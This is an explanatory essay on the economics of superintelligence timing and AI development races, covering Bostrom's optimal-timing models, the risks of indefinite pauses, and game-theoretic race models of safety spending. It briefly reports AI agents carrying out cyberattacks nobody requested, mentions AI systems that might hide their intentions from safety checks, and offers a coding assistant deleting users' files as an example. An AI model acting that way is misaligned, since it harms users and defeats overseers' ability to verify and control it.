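The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the second argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today would want someone to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He leaves aside people who do not yet exist, a restriction philosophers call a *person-affecting* view.

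About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He thinks Russian roulette is a bad analogy because a person who declines to play is safe.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone with probability p, launching raises average remaining life when

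(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or when p is below about 97 percent.

The inputs are rough, but moderate changes to them make little difference to the tolerable risk. The 40 years is global life expectancy (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years comes from a death rate of about 0.07 percent a year. Bostrom's range of 0.05 to 0.08 percent gives 1,250 to 2,000 years, and a tolerable risk of 96.8 to 98 percent.

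The size of the medical benefit matters far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the tolerable risk would be 33 percent. Discounting future years also matters. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a life with an average of 1,400 years left is worth about 33 years today, and one with 40 years left is worth about 18. The tolerable risk then falls to 44 percent, or 72 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good. The 97 percent figure therefore requires both a very large extension of life and no discounting.

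### How long people alive today should wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. In this model, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. Safety research cuts the launch risk by a constant fraction each year. His equations imply that waiting is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

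This is the break-even test for delay with the death rate in place of the discount rate. The small term m₁ appears because people also live through the year of waiting. If p is 20 percent and m₀ is 2.5 percent, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, the risk must fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year for delay to break even.

Bostrom's formula gives the following best waiting times without discounting.

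| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

At a 50 percent risk, the longest waits come when research is slow but still worth waiting for. Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and it doesn't need to last long if research is very fast.

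These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high for a brief delay. In the model, everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but most people now alive will die decades from now. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile in the example if the risk falls by at least 0.5 of a percentage point a year, and if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, so the corrected wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still several years.

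Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

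Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each additional year less than the one before, the waits become longer, but not dramatically.

### Whose lives count, and for how much

People differ greatly in how long a delay would be in their interest. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and a successful launch would give everyone the same long life. A patient with a 10 percent chance of dying this year would agree to a year's delay only if it cut the risk by at least 7.9 percentage points, while a healthy 20-year-old would gain from the delay if the risk fell at all.

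*Prioritarianism* gives extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that it generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failure and less time to wait for better odds. The conclusion could reverse if years of life beyond about 70 added little value, as some people believe, because the young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this belief. He thinks people undervalue old age because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

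Bostrom's framework leaves out several things that people alive today care about. Many want humanity to continue after they die, and for those who value its survival for its own sake, extinction would be worse than the loss of everyone's remaining years. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but finds that it roughly cancels out because the young care about their grandparents and the old about their grandchildren. In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome, which leaves out futures in which people survive under permanent oppression. Counting future generations could also give a very different answer.

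Slowing ageing without superintelligence would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advises developing a system capable of superintelligence quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. He assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios, it is even better to speed up the earlier stage of development so that the productive period begins sooner.

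He also advises launching earlier if test results are good and later if they are bad. In his model, tests raise expected welfare even though they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

The advice depends on someone being able to pause at the end. A developer that speeds up for years and then finds a rival close behind may be unable to pause, and it will have already given up the safer, slower years. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. His argument for speeding up and then pausing rests on his own assumptions about safety research, so it is a weak reason to accelerate now. The case for preparing to pause before deployment is stronger because it holds even if nobody speeds up first.

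### Badly run pauses, rivals and regulators

Bostrom stresses that his calculations do not by themselves support any policy, because a real pause might go wrong. It could come too early, achieve nothing and make people less willing to pause again. If it exempts national security, it could push AI work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden and riskier jump when it ends.

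He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses part of its own lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but may continue after it has served its purpose. A global ban would leave fewer places to evade it, but it would require powerful enforcement and be more likely to become permanent.

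The economist Tyler Cowen raised some of these problems in a 2023 comment on Acemoglu and Lensman's paper. He wrote that early adoption may help people learn about a technology, a point that Gans later developed. He also wrote that a rival nation may have worse values and less reliable safety procedures. A central regulator, he added, might make the technology riskier, for example by driving development into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

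The argument about rivals is strong against a long pause by one country but weaker against a short one, since a developer that is six months ahead and waits three months still leads. Amodei's proposed chip limits are one answer to the danger from rivals.

Doubts about regulators weaken arguments on both sides. If governments regulate badly, a compulsory slowdown may backfire. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second reason for faster growth is that rich societies will choose good safety policy, which is also less likely under bad government.

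### Could a pause become permanent?

In his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, strict rules have helped keep nuclear capacity essentially flat since 1990 without any formal ban. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, so these cases show that restrictions can last indefinitely but not how often they do.

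Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to continue because developers may be unable to prove that a system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Bostrom describes how a delay could also be extended because, whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may be neither old nor sick and so prefer to wait a little longer.

A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Barnett cited estimates that the price of computation halves every two to three years and that, in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computation needed roughly every nine months. If a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, falling prices alone would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Falling prices and better algorithms together would cancel it in about two years. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police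 state.

He was much less certain about brief pauses, and was open to licences for powerful systems and compulsory liability insurance. He was also optimistic about AI, partly basing his case on how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand human morality. In 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that no one had requested, which is evidence that understanding morality does not guarantee good behaviour.

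A reader commented below the essay that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. The reader thought a pause would raise the risk of tyranny only slightly and could deliver most of its benefits without being indefinite. Barnett answered that global totalitarianism is less far-fetched than the reader supposed, because about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies.

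Another reader wanted a moratorium that would turn into permanent rules allowing developers to build systems they had shown to be safe. The reader argued that governments should create a "stop button" now because they may be unable to create one when they need it. Barnett did not object to good permanent rules, but said that a moratorium normally means building nothing until it ends.

The break-even test can show how much it matters that a pause might become permanent. Suppose a pause would cut the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent, only the gains from AI are at stake, and the wait itself does negligible harm. An immediate launch is worth 0.80V. If there is a chance q that the pause never ends, pausing is worth 0.90(1 − q)V, which is more than an immediate launch as long as q is below about 11 percent. Barnett's 10 to 50 percent is not an estimate of q, because it covers restrictions that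 arise in any way, including ones that might eventually end. A fixed end date that a government can extend only on new evidence would lower q, though Germany's three-month moratorium also had an end date and still became permanent.

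## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

Each month that an AI developer spends on safety raises the chance that a rival launches first, so developers with rivals have less freedom to wait. Economists have studied this problem with models in which each developer makes one choice between speed and safety. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice alone. In most of these models, developers take more risk than they would all prefer. Additional rivals make this worse in some models but not in others.

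### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

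Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and sees a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable it is. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and a win is worth s, so it gains 0.01s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, so it loses 0.005. The gain and loss balance at s = 0.5. At any higher shared safety level, each team does better by lowering s a little, so both settle there and the race ends in disaster half the time.

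Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a one-half chance of winning and its AI then has a one-half chance of working. Each would have expected 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety, so both teams are worse off, judged by their own payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues compare outcomes by the probability of disaster and do not separately count gains or losses to the public.

### More rivals and more information

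When n teams do not know their capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to worry about the danger of its own AI.

The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
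|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it accepts defeat only if s is no higher than Δ/e. At e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which means at least a 70 percent chance of disaster.

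Public information does the most harm when skill matters much more than cutting corners. If μ = 10 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose complete safety. The risk is 1.3 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 9.7 percent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and weak teams rarely win. Five such teams are safer than two, with a risk of 0.5 percent, because the best of five is less likely to be weak. But if all capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk to 22 percent, because the top two are more likely to be close in capability.

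In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue that this danger of public information depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In their model, a small lead only makes victory more likely. Public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The original result is therefore a weak argument for keeping capabilities secret.

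Enmity also depends on how the winner shares its gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack 2021) studies an agreement that the winning firm will donate part of its profits to good causes. If it donates half, and every firm values those causes as highly as its own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two firms and public capabilities, the risk in the table then falls from 67 to 42 percent. If the firms care less about the causes, enmity falls by less.

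### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, together they spend more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

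Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose from achieving AGI but races anyway.

A simpler race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A safe AGI earns the winner $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whoever causes it. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. If it wins, the chance that its AGI is safe is 65 percent times the share of its budget spent on safety. In equilibrium, each of n equal firms spends a fraction (n − 1)/(3n − 1) of its budget on speed.

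| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value of reaching AGI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 48% | +$4.0 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 51% | −$2.5 billion |
| 5 | 29% | 54% | −$7.1 billion |
| 10 | 31% | 55% | −$10.3 billion |

The critical number here lies between two and three. With three firms, the firm that reaches AGI first expects to lose $2.5 billion by doing so. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on as before would still face a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $51 billion. Staying in reduces its expected loss to $35 billion, because it might win the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), arguing that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

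This could explain why some AI executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That motive is plausible, but an incumbent seeking protection from new competitors might support the same rules.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above.

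A probable reason is that firms care when AGI arrives. A firm that expects to gain from AGI spends on speed partly to get those gains sooner. If greater resources mean that AGI will arrive soon anyway, the firm has less reason to hurry and can spend more on safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI has a reason to delay it, but when its rivals also have more resources, it can delay AGI only briefly, so it has less reason to hold back.

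### Four policies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some circumstances.

*Consolidation* means having fewer firms. In the simpler race, a merger that leaves two firms instead of three raises the chance of a safe outcome from 48.75 to 52 percent. But two firms may charge more and serve fewer people than three would. Suppose a catastrophe would harm society as much as a safe AGI would benefit it. The merger then improves welfare only if the loss of competition destroys less than 12.5 percent of AGI's value. If a catastrophe would only mean losing the gains from AGI, the limit is about 6 percent. The loss from reduced competition could easily exceed either limit.

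*Resource regulation* can help or harm safety for the reason just given. With few firms, limiting each firm's computing power delays AGI but may make it more dangerous when it comes. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. A tax on computing power raises further second-best problems.

A *commitment* to slow down can help even the firm that makes it. Suppose one of two firms in the simpler race binds itself to spend 10 percent of its budget on speed instead of 20. Its rival's best response is to cut its share to about 15.5 percent, since it can now keep up while spending less. The risk of catastrophe falls from 48 to 44 percent. The committed firm's expected loss falls from $22 billion to $20.7 billion, and its rival's falls to $10.3 billion. Because the rival gains more, each firm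 would rather the other committed first. The commitment must also be credible, which depends partly on how rivals respond over time. Fudenberg and Koh model those responses.

A *cautious public developer* would be a government-backed project that put safety ahead of speed. It might reach AGI first with a safer system, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it could also encourage private firms to be more careful. But it would add a competitor. In the simpler race, when a public developer that spends 10 percent on speed joins two private firms, the risk stays almost unchanged at 48 percent because the private firms speed up slightly. If it instead replaces a third private firm, the risk falls from 51 to 48 percent.

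### When the most reckless developer sets the standard

Mattias Polborn, who co-wrote the AGI paper, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. His *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) assumes that every developer completes some version of the technology and that any version could cause a catastrophe. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions make a version more powerful but also more dangerous, and nobody knows at what point it becomes catastrophic.

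The overall risk depends only on the restrictions of the least strict developer. Any stricter developer can therefore relax to the same level and gain power without adding danger. So all developers end up with equal restrictions, and the one that most wants to win determines how strict they are.

In Polborn's numerical example, the most reckless player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. The parameter α measures how much an advantage in power helps a player win. With two players, one that is 10 percent more powerful wins 57 percent of the time if α is 3 and 95 percent if α is 30. His formula gives these chances of catastrophe.

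| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk in this example, because it would win anyway. If α is 30 and two developers each value winning at a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk is 6.9 percent. Replacing just one of them with the more reckless developer raises the risk to 41.7 percent.

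These are the least risky equilibria. Players could also settle on no restrictions, since no player can reduce the danger by tightening its own restrictions while a rival has none. If power is decisive enough, having no restrictions is the only equilibrium.

Adding developers lowers risk in Polborn's model but raises it in the AGI paper, mainly because the two differ on whose mistakes can cause a disaster. In the AGI paper, only the winner's can, so a developer with many rivals can take risks knowing that they probably won't matter. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its restrictions further than everyone else adds to the danger whether or not it wins, and with many rivals it gains only a small chance of winning.

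Polborn's result also assumes that every version becomes catastrophic at the same unknown point, so ten equally restricted versions are no more dangerous than one. If versions could fail independently, ten with a 2.6 percent risk each would have a combined risk of 23 percent, compared with 13 percent for two with a 6.7 percent risk each. We therefore can't safely conclude from this model that more AI developers would make the world safer.

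Polborn counts only the players' payoffs, and competition lowers even those. With two equally reckless players and α at 30, each expects to lose about 39 percent of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If both were completely safe, each would expect a gain equal to 5 percent of its loss in a catastrophe.

### Why a larger catastrophe may fail to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when one of two rivals should launch an AGI. Launching costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the second mover gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each side loses D. The payoffs are

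Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following.

Suppose V is $30 billion, I is $10 billion, π is 80 percent, D is $200 billion and the winner takes everything. Leading is worth 24 − 40 − 10 = −$26 billion, and following is worth −$40 billion, so both rivals want to launch first even though both expect to lose money. A rival prefers leading when V is above I/π, or $12.5 billion here, but a launch has a positive expected value only when V is above $62.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D to $400 billion widens the region, because it raises the upper limit to $112.5 billion and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

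Uncertainty about an irreversible project is normally a reason to wait, as in the example of the AI tutor. Tan argues that this reason disappears when a rival may take the whole prize during the wait, and when staying out gives no protection from the rival's mistakes. The volatility of V, which normally makes waiting more valuable, does not affect either threshold. But this is partly because Tan compares leading with following at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

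The cancellation is exact only if the rival would launch at the same moment with the same chance of success. Suppose instead that if one side held back, the other would launch a year later, when further research had raised π to 85 percent. If D is $200 billion, leading is worth −$26 billion and following −$30 billion, so leading is better. If D is $400 billion, leading is worth −$66 billion and following −$60 billion, so the rival holds back. A larger catastrophe can therefore deter a launch if one side's restraint gives both sides more time and research during that time raises the chance of success enough. Tan's model assumes that the chance of success rises with time.

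Tan also shows how concern about safety can make a race worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance. If D is $200 billion, beating the rival reduces the expected loss by $20 billion, which is more than the $10 billion cost of launching. The developer would launch first even if its AGI had no commercial value. If each developer believes its own AGI is safer, both have this reason to hurry.

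The planner in Tan's model counts only the two rivals' payoffs, so a catastrophe costs 2D. Counting harm to anyone else would strengthen the case for restraint. Tan proposes private liability and sharing the prize as complementary remedies. In the example where D is $200 billion, giving the second mover 30 percent of the prize raises the lower limit of the suicide region from $12.5 billion to about $31 billion. The region disappears at a share of about 44 percent.

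Tan assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing because the first AGI would bring military and economic dominance. But *Against racing to AGI* argues that it is doubtful whether a winner could completely dominate the losers. If the second mover could keep a substantial share of the benefits, developers would face much less pressure to launch first, even without an agreement to share those benefits.

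### Racing, free-riding and safety that sells

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays damages and withdraws it. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the later market if its product proves safe.

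Suppose two firms use the same technology, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe. If they are safe, the market yields $100 million of profit per period. There is a 10 percent chance that they are unsafe and would cause $1 billion in damages, and one period of testing would reveal the problem for certain. A firm that releases alone without testing expects to make 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −$10 million in the first period. If releasing first gives it 70 percent of the later market instead of half, it expects to gain 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = $18 million later. Each firm therefore releases immediately, so neither gets an advantage, and together they expect to lose $10 million in the first period.

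If releasing first would secure only 60 percent of the later market, the expected gain is $9 million, and no firm would release early if its rival waited. But if a firm expects its rival to release early, doing the same costs it only $5 million because they share the market and the damages. Both may then release untested products only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

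They define social welfare as profits plus consumers' gains minus all harm, including harm for which the firms are not liable. If consumers gain another $100 million per period from a safe product and an unsafe one does $3 billion of harm, early release reduces welfare by $120 million. A single firm would make the socially best choice if its liability were D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is consumers' gain per dollar of profit. In this example, that is $1.5 billion. Full liability would make the firm too cautious because it gets only half the benefit.

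With liability at $1.5 billion, both firms would wait if the first to release would keep 70 percent of the later market. At 90 percent, each would still release early if it expected the other to, so correct liability does not always prevent a race.

Now suppose that testing reveals nothing, so firms can learn whether the product is safe only by releasing it. Liability is $1.5 billion, and releasing first secures 60 percent of the later market. If both firms released the product, they would expect a joint profit of $30 million over the two periods, and society would gain $60 million. But each firm would rather let the other take the risk and enter later if the product proved safe. A firm that goes first alone expects to lose $6 million, so neither does. Gans's argument for learning from use is strongest in cases like this, provided that firms can withdraw the product before it does irreversible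 harm.

Customers may also prefer a product that has proved safe. Choi and colleagues note that the first mover's larger market share can partly represent this preference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is often part of product quality. For example, a coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose customers to safer competitors.

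But the same work argues that companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and it cites reports of leading firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. Tan points to OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its team for controlling highly advanced AI after the team's two leaders left. These reports are consistent with the models, but they don't show how much the companies would have spent on safety without rivals. The incentive to neglect catastrophic risks is clearer, because a lower chance of global catastrophe is a public good that customers enjoy whichever company they buy from.

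## Whether rival developers can slow down together

In most of the models above, each developer chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals. Real developers watch each other and can change speed at any time, so if one speeds up, its rival may stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other in this way, and ask when self-interest alone would keep both at a safe pace.

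### When shared restraint pays both firms

Each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Pacing means keeping to the safety threshold described earlier, which moves at speed g, so that the hazard never begins.

One unit of capability is one year of full-speed development. A firm's profit rises at rate α per unit of its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β per unit of its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β) a year, but there is no hazard.

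Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, the discount rate is r, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. In multiples of today's annual profit, each firm's future is worth

Pacing forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, because a disaster ends all later profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger, which simplifies to

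λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow at 4 percent a year under racing and 2 percent under pacing, so the firms can pace permanently only if the hazard is at least 2 percent a year. Below that level, either firm would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

The discount rate cancels out only because the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Patient firms then have more reason to pace, because they care more about the later, more dangerous years of a race.

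The 2 percent cutoff could be much too low for AI. If racing made profits grow by 40 percent a year, the firms would prefer to pace only once the hazard reached 20 percent a year. The model also requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate. Since the firms ignore the public's losses, they may race at a hazard that society would strongly prefer to avoid.

### Only racing, both, or only pacing

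Slowing down alone costs a firm more than slowing down with its rival, because the rival's continued progress reduces the firm's profit. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, rather than the (1 − g)(α − β) it would give up if both slowed down. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the firm that slows down alone gives up 5 percent a year, which gives a second cutoff.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which behaviour can last |
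|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Only pacing |

Above 5 percent, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the disaster risk it avoids outweighs the profit it loses. Between 2 and 5 percent, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. It would have gained by slowing down if the rival had slowed down too. A public agreement could therefore help in this range even without fines, because each firm would want to keep it as long as it expected the other to.

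Two firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed path. In the middle region the threat is credible, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. It may be less credible in practice, since both firms would gain by returning to the agreement after a breach. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a version without this threat, in which the leader waits while the firm that is behind races to catch up. Companies may be reluctant to give up a lead in this way.

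Starting late makes an agreement harder. If the hazard is 3 percent and the discount rate is 8 percent, with the other numbers as before, then for firms starting at the threshold, pacing is worth 16.7 years of today's profit and racing is worth 14.3. But two firms already above the threshold must first pause while safety catches up, facing the hazard without any growth in profits. In this example they would accept a pause of up to about 3.4 years, enough if they are no more than 1.7 years of full-speed development above the threshold. If they are further above it, both prefer to race.

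Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that follow the threshold give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 1 and 2.5 percent.

### Why hidden progress weakens an agreement

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag during which a rival cannot see a firm's progress. If the lag is one year and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races gains a six-month lead before its rival can react. Even if the rival then starts racing too, the cheater keeps its lead and the extra profit until a disaster happens.

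With the numbers above, pacing can survive a lag of up to 6.3 years if the hazard is 3 percent a year, but only about seven months if it is 2.1 percent. Secrecy is thus most damaging to agreements that were barely worthwhile. However, these rates are for a slow-moving industry. If every rate in the 3 percent example were ten times as high, the longest tolerable lag would fall to seven and a half months.

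Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators like those Amodei proposed. The evaluators' reports would have to reach rivals, or at least warn them when a company exceeded the agreed pace. Reporting only to the company's own board would not shorten the delay before rivals learn of its progress.

### How much slower a common rule would be

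Fudenberg and Koh show when firms might restrain themselves, but not how fast companies would develop AI with or without an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models that speed using illustrative numbers. He studies the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three labs each devote a constant share of their computing power to making AI more capable.

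A lab that finishes earlier receives its payoff sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning that prize over a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the payoffs of all three.

In the cases Gan compares, slower research lets safety knowledge build up before dangerous models arrive, which reduces the cumulative hazard by more than the extra months of exposure add. Each lab slows down until one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by no more than a minimum amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. For N racing labs the hurdle is

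Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The factor N appears because each lab counts only one third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it demands three times the reduction. Discounting and this uncounted hazard together give 0.75 percent a month, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent, because some lab will win the prize however fast the industry goes.

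| What drives the labs, apart from discounting | Hurdle, % a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted hazard | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Uncounted hazard only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The share of the risk we attribute to the contest depends on which of the two causes we remove first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction from removing both. If we first make the labs count all the hazard they cause, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

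The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counted all the hazard it added would face a hurdle of 2.75 percent, with 0.25 from discounting and 2.5 from the contest. Counting only a third of the hazard triples this to 8.25 percent. In this model, either full liability or a prize that does not depend on speed would lower the hurdle a lot on its own, and adding the other would then lower it by less.

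The risk also depends on how much a head start matters and how many labs are racing. It would be 49 percent if a head start mattered half as much, 53 percent with two labs, and 81 percent with four or five.

### What Gan's numbers depend on

These inputs are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of what AI companies are doing. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use exactly half their computing power for capability research. His result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not separate evidence that the contest is that strong.

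If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of that reduction if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and uncounted hazard would push labs past the assumed research share even without a contest. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. But those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so the comparable figure should be higher.

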